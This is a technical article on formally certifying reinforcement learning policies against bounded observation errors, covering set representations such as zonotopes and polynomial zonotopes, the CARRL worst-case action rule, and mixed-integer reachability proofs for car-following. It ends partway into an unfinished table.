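# Certifying reinforcement learning policies against perturbed observations with polytopes and polynomial zonotopes

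## What a robustness certificate says and which sets it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step, the controller receives an observation, which is a list of numbers describing the system's current state, and returns an action. The system then moves to a new state, and a number called the reward scores the step. Training adjusts the controller to maximize the total reward. The resulting function from observations to actions is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, which repeatedly multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate.

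*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses the example of one car following another. The state contains the position, speed and acceleration of both cars. The policy receives only the gap between them and the speed of its own car, and it either accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s². The reward favours staying close, and a gap of zero is a crash. The policy and the system it controls form a closed loop, because each action changes the gap that the policy receives one step later.

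Sensor readings contain errors, and neural networks can react strongly to small changes in their input. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) describes a navigation task in which small perturbations steer a conventionally trained policy into an obstacle. Testing can find such failures but cannot rule them out, because it tries only finitely many of the infinitely many possible sensor errors. Set-based verification replaces the single observation with the set of all observations that the error allows, and computes a set that contains every resulting action. A robustness certificate is a proof, obtained from this computation, that a property holds for the whole set. It can cover the policy alone or, with more work, the closed loop.

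### The error model

Let s be the true state and ε (epsilon) the observation error bound. The policy receives some observation o with

|oᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i.

The possible observations fill a box with sides of length 2ε, centred on the true state. Because the bound is symmetric, a box of the same size centred on an observation contains every true state that could have produced it. The error is otherwise unrestricted. It may depend on the state and on time, its mean may be nonzero, and an adversary may choose it.

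A single ε makes sense only if the coordinates have comparable scales, since 0.1 metres and 0.1 radians are very different errors. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) allows a separate bound for each coordinate, including zero for quantities known exactly. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so the user has to choose a cutoff. Everett suggests two standard deviations, which gives 95 per cent confidence for a single reading. If a sensor with independent errors measures one coordinate for 100 steps, the chance that every reading stays within two standard deviations is below 1 per cent, so a proof about the whole run would need a much wider bound.

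The calculation is simplest for a linear policy, such as one with action u = −0.5 s₁ − 0.2 s₂. At the observation (1, 0), the action without error is −0.5. If each coordinate can be off by up to ε = 0.1, the error in the first shifts the action by at most 0.05 and the error in the second by at most 0.02, so every possible action lies in [−0.57, −0.43]. The policy reaches both ends, at the observations (1.1, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), so here the interval is the exact set of possible actions.

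### Four guarantees

The same error model can support very different claims. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, by the strength of their guarantees, and by temporal scope. Step-wise methods examine one decision, while multi-step methods examine the trajectory that many decisions produce. Proofs about trajectories also differ in where the error enters and in whether they concern safety or reward, so there are four guarantees to distinguish.

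Action bounds cover a single decision. For one box of observations, the verifier computes a set that contains every action the policy can return, such as the interval [−0.57, −0.43] above. The proof requires the network's weights but no model of the environment, so general-purpose neural network verifiers can produce it. Marzari and colleagues consider these verifiers the most mature class of tools. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the verifier must show that no sensor reading in the box makes the policy choose "forward".

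When the policy observes the true state exactly, safety means that no closed-loop trajectory from a given set of initial states enters a given set of unsafe states, either up to some time or for all time. The usual tool for proving this is reachability analysis, which computes the reachable set (all states the system can be in) at each time step.

Safety under observation error lets the sensor err afresh at every step. Everett writes such a loop, for a linear system, as

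xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + c + ωₜ, yₜ = C xₜ + νₜ, uₜ = π(yₜ),

where x is the state, y the observation, u the action and π the policy. The matrices A, B and C and the vector c are known; of the system disturbance ω and the sensor error ν, only the bounds are. The proof must hold for every sequence of errors, including one that pushes the same way each time. A large initial set is no substitute for this, because a policy with exact observations can correct a bad starting point, while a persistent sensor error keeps misleading it.

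A verified return is a proved lower bound on the total reward under every allowed perturbation. Wendl and colleagues train for the corresponding objective, seeking the policy with the highest expected total reward under the worst allowed perturbation. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) gives a weaker guarantee, a lower bound that holds with a stated probability. Neither guarantee implies safety by itself. A trajectory can have a high total reward and still pass through an unsafe state, unless the penalty for such states is large enough to bring the total below the bound.

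Any guarantee beyond bounds on the policy's actions depends on a model of the controlled system, and the certificate applies to that model. Bacci and colleagues state this explicitly, and Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between model and reality as an open problem in the field.

Certifying many single decisions does not establish that the closed loop is safe, as Marzari and colleagues warn. Suppose that sensor error changes a steering action by at most 0.07, that this moves a vehicle up to 0.07 metres sideways, and that nothing in the observation reveals the shift. Each decision is highly robust, but 50 maximum errors in the same direction move the vehicle 3.5 metres, about the width of a traffic lane. If the policy observed its sideways position and steered back, the offset might settle at a few centimetres. The outcome depends on the dynamics, which action bounds do not include.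 The policy also influences which states it will meet, so a drifting system can leave the region where its decisions were checked.

There are also fewer tools for the harder claims. Only three methods in the survey's comparison table verify behavior over several steps, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for comparing multi-step verification methods.

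### From boxes to polynomial zonotopes

A verifier has to store its sets in some form, and the form determines which operations it can carry out exactly. The simplest is the box, also called an interval:

{ x : l ≤ x ≤ u },

with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. In n dimensions it takes 2n numbers. A box cannot record that two quantities move together. Let the leading car be anywhere between 100 and 130 metres along the road, with the follower always exactly 20 metres behind. The follower is then between 80 and 110 metres. The smallest box around these states also contains the pair "leader at 100, follower at 110", which is a crash that cannot occur.

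A polytope is a bounded set with flat faces. One can describe it by linear inequalities,

{ x : A x ≤ b },

where each row of A and entry of b give one inequality, or as all weighted averages of its corners. The choice has consequences. Two polytopes in inequality form intersect cheaply, by joining their lists of inequalities, but adding them can take time exponential in the dimension. With corners, multiplication by a matrix is easy and intersection is NP-hard, so that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes*, note that neither form handles all the basic operations in polynomial time.

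Template polyhedra avoid part of this cost by fixing the directions of the faces in advance. Given a finite list Δ of directions, the tightest template polyhedron around a set S is

The smallest polytope that contains a set S and has face normals from a finite set of directions Δ is { x : δ·x ≤ h(δ) for every δ in Δ }, where h(δ) is the largest value of δ·s over all s in S.

The analysis then only has to compute the offsets h(δ), by solving one optimisation problem for each direction. Boxes are the special case in which the directions are the coordinate axes, and octagons add diagonal directions. In the two-car example, the direction "leader minus follower" and its opposite fix the gap at 20 metres, so the analysis no longer reports a false crash.

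A zonotope consists of a centre c and generators g₁, …, gₘ, vectors that say how far and in which direction the points of the set can move:

{ c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ : every βᵢ in [−1, 1] }.

Every zonotope is a polytope that is symmetric about its centre. A zonotope with m generators in n dimensions can have up to twice "m choose n − 1" faces (Kochdumper, 2022, *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*). With 20 generators in five dimensions, it can have up to 9,690 faces, but storing its centre and generators takes only 105 numbers.

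To multiply a zonotope by a matrix, one multiplies its centre and each of its generators by that matrix. For the linear policy above, the input zonotope has centre (1, 0) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). After multiplication, the centre is −0.5 and the generators are −0.05 and −0.02. The radius is the sum of the generators' absolute values, 0.07, which again gives the interval [−0.57, −0.43].

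The factors βᵢ matter more than the compactness because they carry dependencies from one calculation to the next. One example is a system with a single coordinate, s′ = s + u, a policy u = −0.5 o, an initial state in [−1, 1] and ε = 0.1. With boxes, the action lies in [−0.55, 0.55], and adding the state and action intervals gives [−1.55, 1.55] for the next state. This sum pairs the highest state with the highest action, although the policy's action is negative at the highest state. After ten steps the box has grown to about ±63. A zonotope writes the state as β₁ and the action as −0.5β₁ − 0.05β₂. Their sum is 0.5β₁ − 0.05β₂, which lies in [−0.55, 0.55], and after ten steps the bound has shrunk to about ±0.101.

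Everett reports the same effect for a small neural network that controls a double integrator (a mass pushed along a line). Bounding the actions and then applying the dynamics produced a reachable set about 650,000 times as large as the box around simulated states. Keeping the link between state and action reduced this ratio to about 1,600 and took slightly less computing time.

Zonotopes, like all polytopes, are convex: they contain the straight line between any two of their points. The states that a nonlinear system reaches often form a curved region instead. Polynomial zonotopes can represent such regions by multiplying generators with products of powers of shared factors:

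{ c + m₁(α)g₁ + … + mₕ(α)gₕ + β₁q₁ + … + βᵣqᵣ : every α and β in [−1, 1] }.

Each mᵢ(α) is a product such as α₁³α₂. Several generators may share the dependent factors α, while each independent factor β belongs to only one generator. With a single factor α, the generators (1, 0) for α and (0, 1) for α² describe the arc of a parabola from (−1, 1) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). The midpoint of its endpoints, (0, 1), is not on the arc, so no convex set can describe the arc exactly.

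Kochdumper and Althoff proved that every bounded polytope can take this form. A polytope is the convex hull of its corners, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them, and one can build it up by joining in one corner at a time. To join two sets, one takes all points ½(1 + λ)s₁ + ½(1 − λ)s₂ with λ in [−1, 1]. This multiplies the existing factors by a new factor λ, and the result is again a polynomial. The triangle with corners (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), for instance, becomes

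(0, 1) + λ(0.5, 0) + μ(0, −1) + λμ(0.5, 0).

Setting μ = 1 gives the base of the triangle, and μ = −1 gives its tip. No ordinary zonotope can represent a triangle, because a triangle is not symmetric about a centre. The converse of the theorem is false. Kochdumper and Althoff show this by taking three generators that form a polytope and assigning them to the factors in a different order, which produces a set with curved edges.

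The theorem does not guarantee that the conversion is efficient. Kochdumper's algorithm starts from the corners, and a 20-dimensional box has more than a million, although for a box one can write down the 20 generators directly.

In the table, "yes" means that the result is exactly a set of the same type, and "no" means that the method must use an enclosure, a set that contains every possible value and perhaps others. The sum of two sets, which is used to add bounded noise, contains every point of one added to every point of the other. The entries come from Kochdumper's comparison, except those for template polyhedra, which follow from the definition.

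| Set | Linear map | Sum | Intersection | Polynomial map | What grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | no | yes | yes | no | nothing; always 2n numbers |
| Polytope | yes | yes, at exponential cost | yes, cheap only with inequalities | no | faces or corners |
| Template polyhedron | no | not in general | yes | no | nothing per set; one optimisation per direction |
| Zonotope | yes | yes | no | no | generators, with every sum |
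| Polynomial zonotope | yes | yes | no | yes | generators, fastest under polynomial maps |

Exact operations make set representations grow. Adding two zonotopes joins their lists of generators, so the list gets longer over a long calculation. Polynomial maps can add terms faster, since squaring a sum of 20 terms yields up to 210 different products. Implementations therefore apply order reduction, which replaces a set with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. One common method uses a box to enclose generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis. In two dimensions, it would replace (0.1, 0.02), (0.03, 0.1) and (0.02, 0.01) with (0.15, 0) and (0, 0.13). The new set contains the old one but loses the dependencies that the three factors carried.

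### Enclosing a ReLU neuron

A network applies an activation function between its linear steps, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, x). If the input interval [l, u] lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear there (either x or 0) and a zonotope passes through it exactly. If the interval contains zero in its interior, the exact set of outputs, called the image, has a bend that a single zonotope cannot represent exactly.

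The standard remedy is a sloping band around the function. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the formula from earlier zonotope work:

ReLU(x) lies within ±d of the line u/(u − l) · x + d, where d = −ul / (2(u − l)).

For inputs in [−1, 1] the slope is 0.5 and d is 0.25, so the neuron's output is 0.5x + 0.25, plus or minus 0.25. The ReLU touches the upper edge of this band at x = −1 and x = 1 and the lower edge at x = 0, so no narrower band with the same slope could contain it.

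In zonotope form the input is β₁ and the output is 0.25 + 0.5β₁ + 0.25β₂. The new factor β₂ represents the approximation error, and each neuron of this sort adds one such factor. The enclosure is conservative because its output ranges over [−0.5, 1], although a ReLU never returns a negative number. A box would have given the correct range [0, 1], so for a single neuron the zonotope looks like the worse choice.

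The advantage appears when the next layer combines the output with other quantities that depend on x. Suppose it computes ReLU(x) − 0.5x, which equals half of |x| and lies in [0, 0.5]. In the zonotope, the β₁ terms cancel, leaving 0.25 + 0.25β₂, which is exactly [0, 0.5]. Separate intervals for the two terms give [−0.5, 1.5], which is four times as wide.

Applying the band to each neuron, layer by layer, encloses the output of the whole network. The exact image can be computed for ReLU networks, but it can consist of up to 2ᵛ convex pieces for v neurons. Polynomial zonotopes also allow the straight line to be replaced by a quadratic curve, which often follows the bend more closely.

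### Soundness and the three verdicts

A method is sound if its enclosures never leave out a possible value. If a sound enclosure does not intersect the unsafe set, neither does the true set it contains, and the verdict is "proved". For a closed loop, Everett requires the enclosure to avoid the unsafe set at every time step, and if the task includes reaching a goal, the last reachable set must also lie entirely inside the goal region.

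An overlap between the enclosure and the unsafe region does not settle whether the network is safe, because the overlap may contain only outputs that the network cannot produce. Suppose outputs below −0.25 are unsafe for the neuron above. Its enclosure [−0.5, 1] overlaps the unsafe region even though the neuron is safe, so a verifier that has only this enclosure must return "unknown".

The answer "refuted" requires its own evidence, most simply a counterexample, which is an allowed observation that leads to an unsafe action. If actions above −0.45 are unsafe for the linear policy, the observation (0.9, −0.1) is a counterexample because it produces −0.43. An enclosure that lies wholly inside the unsafe set also refutes safety, and Marzari and colleagues define a violation in reachability-based verification this way. This test is stricter than necessary, because a single allowed observation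 that leads to an unsafe action already makes a policy unsafe. For closed loops, Kochdumper uses a sharper test, which computes an inner approximation containing only states the system can reach and checks whether it intersects the unsafe set.

Splitting the input set and treating the parts separately can often resolve an "unknown" result. Cutting the interval [−1, 1] at zero gives two halves on which the ReLU is linear. The outputs are then exactly 0 and [0, 1], and the previously "unknown" neuron is proved safe. On Everett's double integrator, splitting the initial set into 16 parts reduced the enclosure from about 1,600 to about 35 times the size of the box around simulated states, while computing time rose from 0.017 to 0.263 seconds. Splitting works best when few coordinates are uncertain, since even halving each of n coordinates once makes 2ⁿ parts.

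Complete answers take a long time to compute for the same reason. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for finding every input on which a policy violates a property. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method, PREMAP, covered 90.8 per cent of the unsafe inputs in 12.8 seconds.

Since conservatism comes from the method, the same policy can pass or fail certification depending on the choice of set. Bacci and colleagues analysed a network trained for the car-following task. When they used boxes, the computed reachable set included a gap of zero between the cars, so they could not exclude a crash. They then used directions chosen to track the gap instead, and proved the same network safe for unlimited time.

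## Choosing discrete actions by their worst-case value: CARRL

A controller has to act even when a verifier returns "unknown", and a "refuted" verdict does not show which action to take instead. Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL (CARRL) therefore looks for the action with the best worst case, given that the true state may lie anywhere in a box around the observation. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents the method and extends an earlier conference paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019). A later paper on autonomous driving, *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), uses the same acronym for a different method.

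CARRL applies to policies that choose from a finite list of actions. Many such policies rely on a network that estimates the value of each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = the expected sum of γᵗrₜ after taking action a in state s,

where rₜ is the reward t steps later and γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a common form of this network, and a DQN agent takes the action with the highest value at its observation. To mislead it, an attacker only has to find a nearby observation at which a bad action has the highest value. CARRL keeps the trained network as it is and changes only the rule for picking an action.

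### The lower bound and the decision rule

Let o be the observation and εᵢ the error bound for coordinate i. The worst-case value of action a is

W(o, a) = the minimum of Q(s, a) over all s with |sᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i.

Ideally, the agent would take the action with the highest W. Computing W exactly for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so it is too slow for a robot in motion. CARRL instead computes a lower bound L(o, a) on W(o, a). It adapts Fast-Lin, an algorithm for checking image classifiers, to inputs whose coordinates have different scales.

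The computation first finds a range [l, u] for the input z of every neuron, layer by layer. Where a range contains zero, the method uses the two edges of the sloping band from the previous section:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

It then works backwards from the output for action a. Where a neuron enters with a positive weight, the lower line replaces it, and where it enters with a negative weight, the upper line does. After the last replacement, only a linear function of the state remains, with Q(s, a) ≥ A·s + Γ throughout the box. The minimum of a linear function over a box has a closed form:

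L(o, a) = A·o + Γ − Σᵢ εᵢ|Aᵢ|.

Each action has its own A and Γ. CARRL takes the action with the highest L. Swapping the roles of the two lines gives an upper bound U(o, a). If every εᵢ is zero, L equals Q and CARRL acts like DQN.

### An illustrative example with two actions

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot measures the gap x to an obstacle, in metres, and can go straight or swerve. Its network computes

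Q(x, straight) = 1 − 4·ReLU(1 − x),

Q(x, swerve) = 0.7 + 0.3·ReLU(x − 1).

The observation is 1.1 and ε is 0.3, so the true gap lies between 0.8 and 1.4 metres. For "straight", the neuron's input 1 − x lies in [−0.4, 0.2]. Its weight is negative, so the upper line applies: ReLU(1 − x) ≤ (1.4 − x)/3. This gives Q ≥ (4x − 2.6)/3, which has a minimum of 0.20 at x = 0.8. For "swerve", the weight is positive, so the lower line applies and gives Q ≥ 0.5 + 0.2x, which has a minimum of 0.66.

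| Action | Value at the observation | Exact worst case W | Certified lower bound L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Swerve | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

DQN goes straight and CARRL swerves. The bound for swerving is 0.04 too low because the lower line falls below zero. This error doesn't change the choice here, but CARRL would have gone straight if the bound had fallen below 0.20. Everett and colleagues prove that CARRL agrees with the ideal rule if L is a strictly increasing function of W, for instance when no neuron's range crosses zero and L equals W. Without such a condition, the two may disagree.

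They also derive a certificate of how much value the chosen action a′ can lose compared with the best action for the true state s:

0 ≤ maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ≤ maxₐ U(o, a) − L(o, a′).

In the example, U is 1.53 for "straight" and 0.82 for "swerve", so the bounds guarantee that swerving loses at most 1.53 − 0.66 = 0.87. The largest possible loss is 0.30, at a gap of exactly one metre. Part of the excess comes from the lost-dependency problem again, because the 1.53 occurs at a gap of 1.4 metres and the 0.66 at a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the two linear bounds first, so that both refer to the same gap, would lower the 0.87 to 0.75.

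### Experiments under attack and noise

Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with the same DQN choosing actions by the ordinary rule on three simulated tasks. In two of them, the attacker used the network's gradient to move the observation to the edge of the allowed box, in the direction that favours the action with the lowest value at the true state. The agent's assumed bound can differ from the attacker's, but the guarantees hold only if the assumed box contains the true state.

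In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns 1 per time step up to 200. An attack of size 0.075 on all four coordinates cut DQN's average reward from 200 to 105. CARRL with an assumed bound of 0.1 brought it back to 200.

The guarantee cannot explain CARRL's benefit in the noise experiments. Lütjens and colleagues added uniform noise of up to ±0.25 to all cartpole observations, which reduced the reward from 199 to 141. CARRL raised it to 180 with an assumed bound of only 0.05. If the four errors are independent, all of them stay within 0.05 at about one step in 600. The true state therefore lay outside the box at nearly every step, where the certificate did not apply and the rule helped as a cautious heuristic.

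The second task is collision avoidance. A robot moving at 1 m/s chooses among 11 changes of heading and observes a perturbed position for one other moving agent. Its reward is 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. With attacks of up to 0.23 metres and noise of up to 0.5 metres, collisions fell as CARRL assumed a larger bound on the perturbation. The reward rose until the bound reached about 0.1 and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. With a very large bound, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

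In the video game Pong, the attacker shifted the ball down by up to seven pixels. The agent's reward was highest when the shift it assumed roughly matched the real one. This experiment supports the decision rule but does not test the linear bounds, because the agent tried every possible ball position and computed W exactly. The agent also knew that the attacker only moved the ball down.

The bounds are quick to compute. A collision-avoidance decision took 1.85 milliseconds on one processor, compared with 0.30 for plain DQN. A slower method based on linear programming gives tighter bounds, but it chose the same action in more than 99 per cent of steps when the assumed error was below 0.1. Tighter bounds matter more when the box is large. In an example from Everett's later tutorial, splitting the box into parts let the robot reach its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9, still without a collision.

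### The cost when nothing is perturbed

Lütjens and colleagues report that CARRL reduces the reward only marginally in collision avoidance when observations are exact. Tests by other researchers found a much larger reduction on some tasks. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) used CARRL as a baseline for a rival method on four Atari games and four driving tasks. The paper's attack takes repeated gradient steps and may change each input by up to 5/255 of its range on Atari and 3/255 on the driving tasks. The table gives average scores.

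| Task | DQN, exact | CARRL, exact | DQN, attacked | CARRL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 13 | −21 | 6 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 18.5 | 2 | 15.4 |
| BankHeist | 1,325 | 849 | 0.4 | 790 |
| RoadRunner | 43,380 | 26,510 | 3,940 | 22,100 |
| Highway | 24.9 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 12.4 |
| Merging | 14.8 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Roundabout | 9.6 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| Intersection | 9.9 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 9.0 |

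On Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, CARRL scores 36 to 45 per cent lower than DQN without an attack, but it keeps most of that score under attack, while DQN's score collapses. The trade-off is worse on the driving tasks, where attacks reduce DQN's score less. On the roundabout, DQN clearly beats CARRL under attack. The highway scores vary too much between runs to rank the two methods.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) isolates the effect of the decision rule by applying an ordinary rule and a worst-case rule to the same learned values. The worst-case rule resembles CARRL's, but it takes the minimum over a finite set of candidate states, some of which it rules out using earlier observations and a model of the dynamics. The test was a 5×5 grid with rewards of −1 for each step, +10 for the goal and −10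 for a bomb. With no attacker present, the ordinary rule scored 7.45 and the worst-case rule scored −732. The assumed error was one cell, which on such a small map often puts the bomb within reach of a wrong move. Under the worst-case rule, the agent wandered until the 1,000-step limit in about three quarters of the logged episodes.

On cartpole, using a network that had never been trained under attack, the same rule scored the maximum of 500 with exact observations, under random noise and under a search for harmful perturbations. The ordinary rule fell to about 300 under both disturbances. How much caution lowers the score seems to depend on how large the error bound is compared with the distances that matter in the task.

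Earlier observations may matter as well. CARRL uses only the current observation, so it can guard against states that earlier ones have already ruled out. Venkatesh and colleagues tested a memoryless agent of this kind on a continuous version of the grid. Without an attacker, it averaged −0.55, compared with 3.67 for the agent with memory. They also trained the two networks differently, so the gap is not due to memory alone.

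### What the certificate covers

CARRL certifies bounds on the value network's output at one time step. For every state in the box, the network's value for the chosen action is at least L and falls short of the network's best value by no more than the stated amount. Everett and colleagues call this "certified" and reserve "verified" for proofs that no allowed perturbation changes a decision. CARRL gives no such proof, since a different observation of the same state may lead it to a different action.

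Even with a perfect network, the agent may also collect less reward than the certified value. The network learned from exact observations, so its values are correct only if the agent's observations are exact from the next step on. Suppose a corridor leads to a junction with two exits. A reward of 1 lies behind the left exit if some coordinate c is +0.05 and behind the right exit if c is −0.05, and ε is 0.1. At the start of the corridor, walking on is worth 1 in both cases, because an agent with exact observations will pick the correct exit. The certified lower bound of 1 on the network's value is therefore correct. But at the junction, the sensor may report c = 0 in both cases, and whichever exit the agent takes for that reading, its return is zero in one of them.

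One response is to include the attacker in training, so that the learned values reflect future errors. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) does this with the worst-case rule, but the values may then fail to converge. A problem with perturbed observations may not have a fixed policy that is best from every initial state. Other methods bound the total reward directly. In their review of the field, Li, Panda and Xiang describe CARRL as certifying action values and several later methods as certifying cumulative reward (*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, 2026).

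Even an accurate value does not guarantee safety over time, because it averages over possible futures. In the collision-avoidance task, a true expected return of 0.66 could mean a 27 per cent chance of a crash, if every run ended at the goal or in a collision and later rewards were not discounted. Everett and colleagues present the value function as a first step towards taking feedback into account, since it summarises the consequences of an action, but they do not compute which states the closed loop can reach.

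### When the learned values are wrong

All of these bounds concern the network, and the network may misjudge an action. The proofs avoid the problem by assuming that training has found the optimal values Q*. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that this will not hold exactly and suggest a correction. If the network's error is at most α for every state and action, then

L(o, a) − α ≤ Q*(s, a) ≤ U(o, a) + α

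for every s in the box. They note that the correction leaves the choice of action unchanged, because it lowers every action's bound by the same amount.

The inequality is valid, but it only weakly answers the objection. The certificate of lost value grows by 2α, from 0.87 to 1.27 in the example if α is 0.2. The chosen action stays the same, and it can be the wrong one. The lower bounds in the example were 0.66 and 0.20, so swerving is certain to have the better true worst case only while α is below 0.23. The main problem is that CARRL offers no way to compute α, which must hold across the whole box, including states that the agent rarely or never met in training. The researchers call convergence a major open problem in deep learning, and they leave open how to include poorly explored states in the guarantee.

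Their experiments suggest that this problem occurs in practice. According to Lütjens and colleagues, the robot runs away partly because a large box contains states far from the training data, where the network's values are inaccurate. The later paper adds that cautious actions can also carry the robot into unfamiliar states. A larger error bound therefore lets the certificate cover more sensor errors but makes the values it is based on less reliable.

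Accurate values would not remove this behaviour entirely. If every move towards the goal might end in a collision, the worst-case rule makes the agent stop or retreat, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The task's rewards favour the same choice, since never arriving earns 0 and a collision earns −0.25.

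## Polyhedra with fixed directions: proving safety for unlimited time

CARRL bounds the value of one decision but does not compute where a long series of decisions leads. To prove that a car never crashes, a verifier has to track the set of all possible states through the policy and the dynamics, and eventually show that no new states can appear. The most direct approach is to compute every set exactly, but this works for only a few steps.

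### Exact images and why they multiply

Each ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and returns zero. For a given on/off pattern, a layer of ReLUs is a linear function, and the inputs that produce the pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron. A verifier can add these inequalities to the input polytope and apply the linear function to get a polytope of outputs. Doing this for every pattern gives the exact set of outputs as a union of polytopes. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018) use this method in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* for policies that control a system with several linear modes.

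Suppose a layer has the two neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1]. Only the first neuron is on when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. The image is therefore two line segments that meet at a right angle, which no single polytope can represent exactly.

A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns. Many of them never occur, but the number of polytopes still grows quickly when the policy runs in a loop. Xiang and colleagues tested a system with two state variables and a policy with four hidden neurons. Four lines cut a plane into at most 11 regions, so the hidden layer can split one polytope into as many as 11. If every polytope split into 11 at each step, there would be 161,051 after five steps and about 26 billion after ten.

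Xiang and colleagues therefore replace the union with its convex hull after every step. This leaves a single polytope but adds states that the system cannot reach. In their test, this method proved the loop safe for five steps. Over ten steps, the hulls overlapped the unsafe region, so the result was "unknown", although none of 400 simulated trajectories entered that region.

### One step as an optimisation problem

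Bacci and colleagues avoid listing the patterns. They fix a set of directions in advance and compute how far the next state can lie in each of them. For a direction δ, an action a and a polyhedron S of current states, the problem is:

maximise δ·p

subject to

- p = f(s, a) + c (the next state),
- o = g(s) + d (the observation),
- the network chooses action a at o,
- s in S, c in C, d in D.

The function f describes the dynamics, and g describes the quantities that the policy observes. C contains the possible disturbances of the system, and D contains the possible observation errors. The maxima for all directions are the offsets of a template polyhedron that contains every possible next state in this case. If the dynamics have several modes, such as a ball in flight and a ball hitting the ground, each mode has its own optimization problems. The union of the resulting polyhedra contains all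 states at the next step.

The car-following task has two actions and eight directions, so each current polyhedron requires solving 16 problems. Although the policy's 128 hidden neurons can have up to 2¹²⁸ on/off patterns, each polyhedron leads to at most two new polyhedra, one per action. The method is coarser than exact propagation, but unlike a single convex hull, it keeps the outcomes of different actions separate.

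The network chooses the action with the highest output, so it can choose action a only if output a is at least as large as every other output. This condition is a list of linear inequalities. If two outputs tie, the program allows both actions, so the enclosure remains sound.

### Encoding one neuron

The remaining difficulty is the ReLU, which is not linear. Let v be the neuron's input after weights and constant, and z its output. Bacci and colleagues add a variable q that can only be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

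0 ≤ z − v ≤ M·q,

0 ≤ z ≤ M·(1 − q).

If q = 0, the first line gives z = v and the second requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. If q = 1, the second line gives z = 0 and the first then requires v ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. For v in [−1, 1], the outputs range over exactly [0, 1], while the zonotope band in the first section gave [−0.5, 1].

With these variables, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) lists ReLU policies and piecewise linear systems among what such programs can model exactly. Solvers search over the values of the q variables and discard groups of patterns that cannot improve the result, but the search still takes exponential time in the worst case.

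The constant M must be at least as large as the absolute value of any value v can take. Suppose M is 2 but v can reach 3. Then q = 0 fails because z would exceed M, and q = 1 fails because v is positive. The program has no solution for that state and omits it without warning, so a "proof" could miss a crash. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the thesis that expands on the method, Bacci (2021) says that M can be set from the reachable bounds or by trial and error. Only the bounds guarantee soundness.

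The method represents the linear parts of the dynamics exactly and approximates the nonlinear parts. It divides the relevant state variables into a grid of small boxes and uses interval arithmetic to compute a range of results for each box. It then adds the resulting table to the program, with one integer variable per box to select the active row. Smaller boxes give tighter ranges but add more integer variables.

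### From one step to all time

Let X₀ be the initial set, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the sets computed for later steps. The analysis stops with a proof when it finds a k for which

Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁

and none of these sets contains an unsafe state. Any state in the union on the right belongs to some Xᵢ, and its successor belongs to Xᵢ₊₁. That set is either in the union already or is Xₖ, which the union contains. No trajectory can therefore leave the union, however long the system runs. A set with this property is called invariant.

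The method never returns "refuted". It stops without a conclusion if an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, and it may run forever because nothing guarantees that the sets stop growing.

A small invented example shows how observation error changes the calculation. A car's gap to the one ahead starts between 9 and 11 metres. The network scores braking as ReLU(10 − o) and accelerating as ReLU(o − 10), where o is the observed gap, so it accelerates when o is above 10 and brakes when it is below. Accelerating shrinks the gap by one metre and braking widens it by one. The observation error enters the program as one extra variable d:

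o = s + d, −ε ≤ d ≤ ε.

The solver chooses d along with the other variables. For ε = 0.5, the smallest next gap after accelerating is 8.5 metres. This occurs when the true gap is 9.5 metres, the sensor reads 10, and the car moves 1 metre closer.

| Error bound | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
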